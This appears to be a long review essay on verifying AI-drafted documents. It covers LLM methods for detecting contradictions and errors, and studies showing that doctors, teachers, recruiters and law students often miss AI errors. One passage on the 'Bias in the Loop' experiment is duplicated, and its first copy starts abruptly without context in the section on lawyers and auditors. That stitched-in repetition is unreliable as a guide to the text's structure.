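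The most successful method, VeriSpec, broke the document into 405 rules and attached to each one the examples and exceptions needed to interpret it. There were more than 80,000 possible pairs to compare, so the researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then examined each group five times. To report a conflict between two rules, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the attached context resolved the conflict.

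One confirmed conflict arises when a user supplies broken code and asks the model to add comments and return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to return code that runs. Grouping the rules by section missed this conflict because the two rules are in different sections.

Requiring proof cut the reports from 221 to 13 and still found as many real conflicts. Model fees rose from about $47 to $56, but two people had to check every report, so having fewer reports saved much of their time. With only 13 reports, the method's precision could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 64%.

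Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, divided the work by type of error. They planted 7,306 errors of 25 types in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 in each. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 51% of them. The researchers then added a specialist prompt for each of five broad categories, more prompts for high-risk types of error, and some rule-based scans. This raised the share found to 73%, compared with 83% for human reviewers. When they removed the prompt that covered the whole document and every category, the share fell to about 42%, lower than with the single prompt.

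The study doesn't report precision, and its overall score includes only a small penalty for false alarms: 100 wrong flags on a document lower it by 7.5%. The score implies that the split system raised more than 100 flags per document that matched no planted error, and about 11 that did. The same calculation gives roughly 50 unmatched flags for the human reviewers, so some of these flags may mark real errors that weren't planted, or planted errors given the wrong label. Even so, a reviewer would have to check a long list of flags.

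### Asking the model to reconsider

Self-criticism needs only one more prompt. The model is given the document and its first answer, and it keeps the answer if it is very confident or revises it if not. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues) tested this in January 2026 with two older models on 891 short documents, about half of which contained one contradictory sentence.

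| Method | GPT-4o, recall | GPT-4o, false alarms | Llama 3.2 90B, recall | Llama 3.2 90B, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 76% | 40% | 62% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 79% | 30% | 61% | 34% |
| Self-criticism | 67% | 14% | 27% | 12% |

Self-criticism lowered GPT-4o's recall by nine points and removed almost two thirds of its false alarms. Its Youden's J rose from 0.36 to 0.53, so the model not only flagged fewer documents but also got better at distinguishing those with contradictions from those without. Llama's J fell from 0.36 to 0.15 because it withdrew more than half of its correct flags. A firm would therefore have to test its own model before relying on the method. Even with self-criticism, GPT-4o is a weak checker where errors are rare. If one document in 100 had a contradiction, about 4.5% of GPT-4o's flags would be correct, up from 1.9% without self-criticism.

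The majority vote also helped GPT-4o here, but not Llama. GPT-4o's false alarms may have varied from run to run, which would let a vote remove them. A vote is less likely to remove errors caused by misread definitions, because those tend to recur.

Tan and colleagues also tried repeating the check. Whenever the model named contradictory sentences, a program deleted them and ran the prompt again, until the model found no more. The share of flawed documents in which GPT-4o named the planted sentence rose from 54% to 63%, but the average number of sentences it named per document grew from two to six. A final prompt to shorten the list brought that average back to about two, but the share fell to 57%. The full procedure took about four extra calls per document and raised the share by three or four percentage points.

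In another version, the final prompt allowed the model to reject all the suspect sentences and judge the document error-free. Of the verdicts GPT-4o changed this way, 53% had originally been correct. The prompt included only the suspect sentences, not the rest of the document, which may explain why these changes were no more accurate than chance.

### Debate with reference works

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model argue over clinical notes. A search tool gave one copy passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other passages from WebMD, a consumer health site, so that a gap in one source would not mislead both. If the copies disagreed, each answered the other's argument. A third copy then judged the debate using the arguments and retrieved passages, without seeing the note. Finally, a set of fixed rules could cancel a flag, for instance if neither side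 had named both a wrong term and its replacement.

The researchers tested this on the 597 exam-based texts in MEDEC's test set. The table gives the results for GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Method | Recall | False alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 28% | 11% | 0.17 |
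| One model with WebMD passages | 30% | 9% | 0.20 |
| Debate without passages | 80% | 70% | 0.10 |
| BLUEmed | 64% | 25% | 0.39 |

Debate on its own mostly made the model more likely to flag something as an error. Combining debate with references clearly improved results, but the study didn't test how much of the improvement came from the final rules. Several of those rules target false alarms that the researchers had seen during development.

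BLUEmed takes four to six model calls and costs about $0.04 per note, so expense is unlikely to stop a hospital from using it. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle, since BLUEmed judged 69% of the texts correctly, while GPT-5 reached 72% on the same texts with one ordinary prompt. Using a newer model in the debate does not necessarily help, as GPT-5.2 scored only 61% inside BLUEmed.

### Fixed rules

A script that checks cross-references lists every clause number in a contract and every reference to a clause, then reports any reference without a match. It gives the same result every time and never skips a page. But it checks only whether the referenced clause exists. If clause 7 refers to clause 9.1 instead of clause 10.1, the script reports the error only if there is no clause 9.1.

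Panda's program for checking accounts had the same strength and weakness. Its 15 rules found every error in the links between statements but only 14% of the errors in comparisons with the previous year. With the tightest tolerance, the program found a 0.5% error about as often as a 20% one, because detection depended on whether any rule covered the altered figure.

Two studies compared rules with language models on real company filings, using errors that a public set of data-quality rules had already caught. Each system had to give the reported figure and the figure that the rules implied. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested three approaches on 1,000 such errors. Rules alone got 86.7% right. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a single agent that could call the same rule checks, got 68.6%, partly because 19% of its answers were unusable. A team of three Sonnet agents with the rule checks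 got 87.7%, correcting 11 of the rules' mistakes and making one right answer wrong. With three of the six models tested, the team did worse than the rules alone.

The Sonnet team added more when the rules covered less. With a reduced set of rules on 300 of the errors, it scored 69.7% when it had to accept the rules' verdicts and 84.3% when it could also report violations the rules had missed. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, fell from 68.3% to 59.7% when it was allowed to do the same. Every case contained a known violation, so the false alarm rate is unknown for both versions.

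Beskorovainyi entered a program with no AI in a 2026 contest on the same task and reported the result in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026). The program worked through 680 cases in 1.4 seconds and got 95.3% right, compared with 97.8% for the best entries. Both studies favour fixed rules, because fixed rules produced the correct answers. They show that a program is cheaper and usually safer once someone has written down the relationship to check, but neither test could include an error that no rule describes.

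Rules do much worse when the facts they need are in free text. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a rule-based prescription checker with one that added a language model. The rules found none of the risks to special groups, such as patients with failing kidneys, because hospitals often record those conditions in notes rather than in database fields. The combined system found most of these risks, and its flags were more precise in every category. It still raised false alarms about routine hospital uses of drugs that the official drug information doesn't list.

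In *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a rule-based checker could handle only 16.5% of consumers' questions about non-prescription medicines, even though dose limits are among the easiest rules to write. It answered 5.7% of all the questions correctly, about a third of those it could handle. Language models answered every question but often misapplied the dosing rules.

### Matching the method to the error

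Fixed rules are well suited to catching arithmetic errors, undefined terms and references to missing clauses, but these may be a small share of all errors. *FinVerify* (2026) sorted 190 errors that AI systems made when answering financial questions. In 76%, a figure or field was missing from the cited source or disagreed with it. Another 17% involved the wrong formula or definition. The remaining 7% were errors of arithmetic or sign, wrong periods, and mismatched units or companies. The paper's system therefore uses a language model to pick out the figures and their context, a program to discard any quotation that doesn't appear in the source, and fixed rules for the remaining checks. The same division would suit checking a dose in a clinical note, provided the model reads the dose and the patient's condition correctly.

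To find contradictions between distant clauses, the checker has to group related passages and make the model prove each conflict. For a renamed or narrowly defined term, the model needs to see the contract's own definition next to each use. Single prompts are especially weak at catching terminology errors. GPT-5.5 found 82% of the passages that went beyond a Chinese standard's stated scope, but only 19% of the errors in terminology. To catch a wrong diagnosis or an outdated law, the checker needs a reliable reference, and a debate between models helps only if they can consult one.

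Repeated runs and self-criticism are best kept for errors that the checker catches in only some runs and false alarms that it raises in only some runs. A firm can identify these by running its checker several times on documents with known errors. Neither method gives the model new information, so neither can reveal an allergy that the note leaves out.

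## How often professionals catch errors in AI output

A person usually has to approve what a firm's AI produces. In an experiment close to everyday medical work, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. But law students checking court files found more defects with an AI's help than without it.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes good use of an AI tool in terms of how often people accept its correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output.

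### Doctors answering patients' messages

Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal, and more than 100 US health systems use AI to help with the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025), in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation, edit them and "send" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

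- One had a typo in the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

A physician who knew the drug and the current vaccine advice could catch the errors in the first two drafts. The other two might look sensible on their own. To find their errors, the physician had to go back to the patient's message and work out what the symptoms meant.

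In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed the errors in 66.6% of those four drafts, and only one physician corrected all of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft without changing a word. That is seven to nine people per draft, so another four to eight must have edited it and left the error in. Editing is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked the content. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials in real clinics, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. Those edits show that the clinicians read the drafts, but not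 how many errors they removed.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply with an error in it, at least 14 had both sent an error and called the drafts safe.

The numbers are rough because the study included only 20 physicians. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. The researchers also chose only four errors to test, and a different four could have given a quite different average.

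A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of physicians replying to the same messages without AI, so nobody knows how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis anyway. The physicians' recall of about 33% is close to the 30% assumed earlier for a complacent reviewer, but without a figure for unaided physicians, Biro and colleagues can't show that the AI made them worse. Their results do show that review by a physician was a weak safeguard in this simulation.

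Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That may be part of the explanation, but 4 of the 18 drafts were wrong (22%), and a physician who noticed even two of them would have had good reason to become more careful. It seems at least as likely that the physicians trusted the drafts from the start, or that they read quickly for tone without making their own diagnosis. Physicians could be even less attentive in a real inbox, where errors are presumably rarer.

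### The same wrong mark, with two labels

To isolate the effect of AI, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece identical errors and changed only who had supposedly made them. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, then gave the mark they thought it deserved. Half were told the proposed mark came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI grading system.

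The experiment tested whether the teachers would overrule a proposed mark that was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the work deserved a 2. A list beside the work labelled each answer correct or incorrect, so the teachers didn't have to search for the error.

The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the correct mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3.

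| Proposed mark | Deserved mark | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. For the lenient error, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

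Under both labels, teachers corrected the harsh error more fully than the lenient one, perhaps because they were reluctant to give anyone a 2. They fell well short of full correction even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and they had a list of the right answers, so much of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to any number already on the page. The AI label added about 0.2 to 0.3 points to an error of roughly 1.4.

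The reason for the label's effect is less clear than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of it to teachers seeing the AI as more able. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also answered these questions only after giving their mark. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that familiarity with technology protects a reviewer from the label's effect.

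Doctors can stick to an AI's classification even as evidence against it accumulates. DHInsights reports an experiment by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI misclassified patients' sensitivity to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it. The doctors saw these outcomes but failed to notice that the treatment didn't work. Members of the public had made a similar mistake in an earlier study.

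### Better AI and less effort

The teachers saw only one mark each, so they could not learn how reliable the AI was. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, looked at what happens when people know whether their system is good or mediocre.

Dell'Acqua begins with a simple model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can either follow the AI or study the application, which takes effort C, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. Studying is worthwhile only if the AI leaves the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, a recruiter whom the AI has made 80% sure will study the application and, in the model, always decide correctly. If a better AI makes the recruiter 92% sure, the recruiter will follow it without studying the application and be wrong 8% of the time.

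To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test. The recruiters had to pick the candidates whose maths was above a set level, so every decision had a known right answer. They received their normal hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or a near-perfect one, and told them how accurate their AI was. They assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI while receiving feedback on their decisions. The results in the table come from the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the groups with AI are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

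| AI | AI right | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters right | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, but almost as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference is therefore better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by the better one making them lazy. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, hardly differed between the groups.

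The difference in accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI made the right decision one percentage point more often, but chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.52). They also did better on a ten-point score that took their confidence into account (7.37 against 7.16), though that result was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more adjustments). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings "clear and striking", which is a fair description of the result for time spent but not of the result for accuracy.

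The averages also give a rough estimate of how often the recruiters caught the AI's errors. Each decision was a yes or a no, so a recruiter who overruled a wrong recommendation was always right. The figures in the table imply that recruiters with the better AI overruled about half of its wrong recommendations and about 22% of its right ones. With the weaker AI, they overruled about 95% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones.

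The 95% looks too high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, and it would change if the AI's accuracy on these particular applications was not exactly 75%. Some of the weaker AI's errors may also have been easy to spot. Still, the estimate suggests that recruiters let more errors through when the AI was better, and that this barely affected their overall accuracy because they also rejected less of its correct advice.

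Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues from the same numbers that for a simple prediction like this, the employer should remove the recruiter instead of trying to keep them attentive. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but adding a recruiter reduced that to about 74%. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and points out that the two groups read slightly different descriptions of their AI. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". These differences in wording could have affected how hard the recruiters worked.

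Collins's argument is weaker for document review, because someone checking a contract or a dose can often compare it with a source and settle the question. A recruiter can't look up a candidate's maths score, so extra effort only slightly improves the guess. Dell'Acqua's model assumes the kind of checking where effort reliably leads to the right answer, but effort didn't do so in the experiment's task.

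### Rejecting advice that was right

The recruiters with the near-perfect AI knew it was right more than 99% of the time but still overruled it in 15% of cases, nearly always mistakenly. Recruiters with more hiring experience gained less from this AI, probably because they trusted their own judgment more. They outperformed unaided recruiters by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the less experienced recruiters.

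Radiologists also tend to give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI's predictions in some cases and extra information about the patient in others. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they already knew. As with the pairs of checkers described earlier, agreement between a radiologist and the AI means less when both are responding to the same evidence.

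Professionals can therefore rely on AI too much in one setting and too little in another, and a firm can't assume that its own staff will trust it too much. Adding AI to a team of experts doesn't necessarily help either. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*) compared teams assessing whether published social science could be reproduced, and found that AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams.

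### Lawyers and auditors

No published experiment seems to have measured how often practising lawyers catch errors in contracts that an AI has drafted or reviewed. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, finds that across legal AI as a whole, researchers have measured how often particular tools produce wrong answers, but not how likely a lawyer is to notice. Williams expects lawyers to catch an invented citation, which they can look up, much more easily than a relevant ruling the AI left out.

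Surveys can't fill this gap. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. But the doctors who called their drafts safe show that people's reports about their own checking may be unreliable.

The closest legal experiment used law students and produced encouraging results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company that sued, but it must first check that the papers meet over a dozen legal requirements. A case file averages about 55 pages, and court staff have about four minutes to review each file.

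Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. In another 10%, the court should have awarded less. The researchers had picked 92 of those cases from requests for judgment. Six of the 92 had defects that should have stopped the case, and the court had granted judgment in all six.

For the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of them saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The assistant marked whether the case met each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on, which the students could view in the original file. The table shows the share of defects each group found, leaving out the two requirements that had no defects.

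| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suing in time | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Overall, the students found 75% of the defects without AI and 84% with it. Six of the eight extra finds came from a single requirement, and Worledge and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences because so few cases had defects. The evidence for a drop in false alarms is stronger, with about a third of the unaided students' objections being right, compared with about half for the students with AI. The students with AI were 26% faster on the average requirement.

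The assistant also made mistakes, and the students caught most of them. For several requirements, though, students accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, the reverse of what happened with the recruiters and the better AI. These differences could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if people can check a recommendation against the page it came from.

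Unlike court staff, these students had a checklist and a recent afternoon of training, and they had more than twice as much time. But they had less experience. A practising lawyer reviewing a client's contract late in the evening, after dozens of others that month, might behave more like the students or more like Biro's doctors.

There is even less evidence on auditors. Accounting researchers have studied how much auditors rely on AI, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cites work on how that reliance changes when auditors provide some of the system's input. But no well-known experiment has had auditors review AI-prepared workpapers (the records of what an auditor tested and on what evidence) that contain a known number of errors.

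*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) does at least show which errors professionals would have to catch. Auditors compared workpapers completed by AI agents with ones completed by other auditors. Sometimes an agent checked only the most obvious document for a detail and concluded that it wasn't available, although a fuller shipping log contained it. At other times, an agent relied on a report prepared by the client, instead of a bank statement, to confirm what customers owed. Agents also changed one part of a workpaper without considering the effect on the rest, and they tended not to leave a question open when the evidence didn't settle it.

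A workpaper with one of these errors can look finished because it states a conclusion and cites a real document. The auditors who found the errors had a correct version to compare it with, but a reviewer on an actual audit would not.

Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker marked it correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had in fact prepared the values by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables.

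The experiment varied three things at random:

- Half the workers had to type the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The AI's values for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Only these seven counted towards the results. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

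| | Values marked wrong | Errors missed | Correct values rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type the right value | Fewer | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without |
| First three values wrong, not right | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Could earn a bonus | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| More sceptical of AI | More | Fewer | More | Higher |

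In *Bias in the Loop*, having to type a correction made workers less willing to call a value wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their accuracy did not fall. It was two points higher in the simple comparison (p = 0.028), but there was no difference after adjusting for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent. The published abstract mentions only the missed errors. Those may well matter more in practice, because a missed error in a contract usually does more harm than a needless query.

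## What makes reviewers check less, and what restores checking

Psychologists knew of two causes of weak checking long before AI systems drafted clinical notes. People searching for something rare tend to stop looking too soon, and people supervising a reliable machine tend to turn their attention to other work. Researchers have since tried many remedies, and most did little. The remedy with the best evidence is planting errors for people to find, but it mainly helps them find errors of the same kind.

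### Rare targets and reliable machines

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated airport baggage and varied how many of the bags contained one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did. People were therefore about four times as likely to miss a target when targets were rare, although they would miss fewer in total (30 per 10,000 bags, compared with 350).

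People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have found this *prevalence effect* in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show it too, so training doesn't remove it. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed.

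All these tasks use images or road scenes, so the evidence for text is indirect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on, whereas older research on vigilance had people watch for brief signals. A document also stays in view, but a lawyer usually goes through a contract line by line and is less likely to leave a whole region unseen. The lawyer can still skip comparing a detail with another page or a source, and most wrong details show up only in such a comparison. The prevalence effect probably applies to document review, but a firm can't assume that its reviewers' misses would also quadruple.

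Research on complacency began with people who monitored automated systems, such as those in aircraft. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traced it to competing tasks, which leave people less attention for monitoring the system. Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

A good AI drafter makes errors rare, which brings on the prevalence effect (reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare). It also gives reviewers a reason to trust it, which leads to complacency. The prevalence effect can also occur when no machine is involved, and reviewers can become complacent whatever the error rate.

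### Checking an AI's figures against company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.) The researchers had in fact prepared the values by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables.

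The experiment varied three things at random:

- Half the workers had to type the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The AI's values for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Only these seven tables counted towards the results. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

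| | Values marked wrong | Errors missed | Correct values rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type the right value | Fewer | More | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without |
| First three values wrong, not right | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Could earn a bonus | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| More sceptical of AI | More | Fewer | More | Higher |

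Having to type a correction made workers less willing to call a value wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their accuracy did not fall. It was two points higher in the simple comparison (p = 0.028), but no different after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time spent. The abstract of the April 2026 version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions the missed errors but not the accuracy. The missed errors may well matter more in practice, because an error in a signed contract usually does more harm than an unnecessary query.

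Workers were no more careful after three wrong values in a row than after three right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers either already had firm opinions about AI or judged each table separately. Three tables is a very short run compared with the hundreds of accurate notes a doctor may sign before one with an error. Since more than half of the later values were wrong, workers had little chance to become complacent.

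Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were keen on AI, which suggests that a firm would not get many sceptics if it recruited reviewers without asking about their attitudes. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so telling a reviewer to be sceptical might not have the same effect.

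The kind of error affected how often workers caught it much more than anything the researchers varied. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, such as a number with two digits confused, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or the wrong scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In one table the AI's value was right, but workers had to know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity to tell. Only 21% accepted it, and more attention would not have helped those who didn't know the rule.

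The time workers spent was a poor guide to how well they checked. They averaged 55 seconds per value, whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct values.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI values, so it can't show whether the AI made anyone worse.

### Having to answer for the check

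Le and Kunz (2026) studied why employees skip the check altogether in *When humans stop thinking*. In six online experiments, 1,370 people, including 160 retail workers, played an employee reviewing something an AI had written. In one experiment, participants compared four social media posts with a clothing shop's instructions. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order instead of orders over $50.

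Some participants read that they had to verify the posts thoroughly, send them to a manager and justify their decisions. Others read that they only had to do a basic check and that the posts would go out without a manager's review. Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and higher scorers accepted more of the wrong posts. The scores had no clear link to whether people accepted the correct posts.

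Kunz and Le's evidence is weaker than their claim, in an article for managers, that the lack of accountability is the "primary driver" of complacency. Their analysis starts from how accountable people felt rather than which instructions they read. That feeling had no significant link to whether people accepted wrong output, except through complacency. In the experiment with the posts, the stricter instructions raised the average feeling of accountability only from 5.63 to 6.07. By the paper's coefficients, that increase would change the odds of accepting a wrong post by less than 10%.

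In the later experiments, low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when participants had a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks, which fits the older finding about competing demands on attention. When participants read that their work was part of a team's, the more complacent ones were also less willing to check the AI's output, but this link did not appear among participants who worked alone. Le and Kunz think that people in teams expect someone else to keep watch.

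In the last experiment, complacent participants were more inclined to accept a wrong letter about a warranty claim when the employer judged staff on whether they had followed the procedure, but not when it judged them on the result. If this holds in real workplaces, a form on which lawyers tick "AI output reviewed" may do little to make them check, because they can complete it without looking for errors.

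### Polished drafts

A well-written draft can also discourage checking. Atlassian, a maker of teamwork software, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two flaws. It described a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests. One group read a rough version, another read an AI-polished version, and a third read the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

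Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough one to report the missing plan and 15% less likely to report the wrong measure. They were also 18% less willing to offer criticism. Yet they spent 62% more time on the review, so a manager judging by time alone would have wrongly concluded that polish made them more careful.

Atlassian says the label almost entirely removed the effect. Its published figures support this for readers' attitudes. Willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough version, and the share who thought the draft was nearly final fell from 37% to 21%. But Atlassian doesn't report how many flaws these readers found, so the label may have made them more willing to comment without making them better at spotting problems. The request for feedback could also account for some of the change.

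Managers and workers aged 46 or over found about as many flaws whether or not the work was polished, but workers under 30 and those in junior posts found far fewer when it was polished. Beck and colleagues also found that workers aged 35 or over missed fewer errors than younger ones. These findings are a concern for firms that have their most junior staff check AI output first.

Both flaws were weaknesses in a plan, and noticing them required thinking about what the plan was for. A wrong figure in a polished report might be easier or harder to notice.

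### When the AI is confident

Two of the researchers behind the radiologist study have also measured how people's effort changes with an AI's confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for every right answer plus a chance of winning $20.

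Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. Dividing time this way is sensible if the AI's probabilities are reliable, as they were here because the researchers had adjusted them to match how often such statements were true. A model's own stated confidence can be much less useful. DeepSeek's, for example, did not help identify the definitions it had misread.

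Participants checked less when the AI was confident, which did little harm in itself, but they still overruled it too often. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true.

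From these results, the researchers calculated how accurate different divisions of labour would be.

| Who decides | AI's estimate shown to people | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Yes | 75.1% |

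In a second experiment with new participants, accuracy came within 1.6 points of every prediction the researchers tested. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50% gives them little information. If a person has to make every decision, showing the estimate is well worth it.

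The case for automation gets stronger as models improve. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy still gave people some of the statements, but it was only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything.

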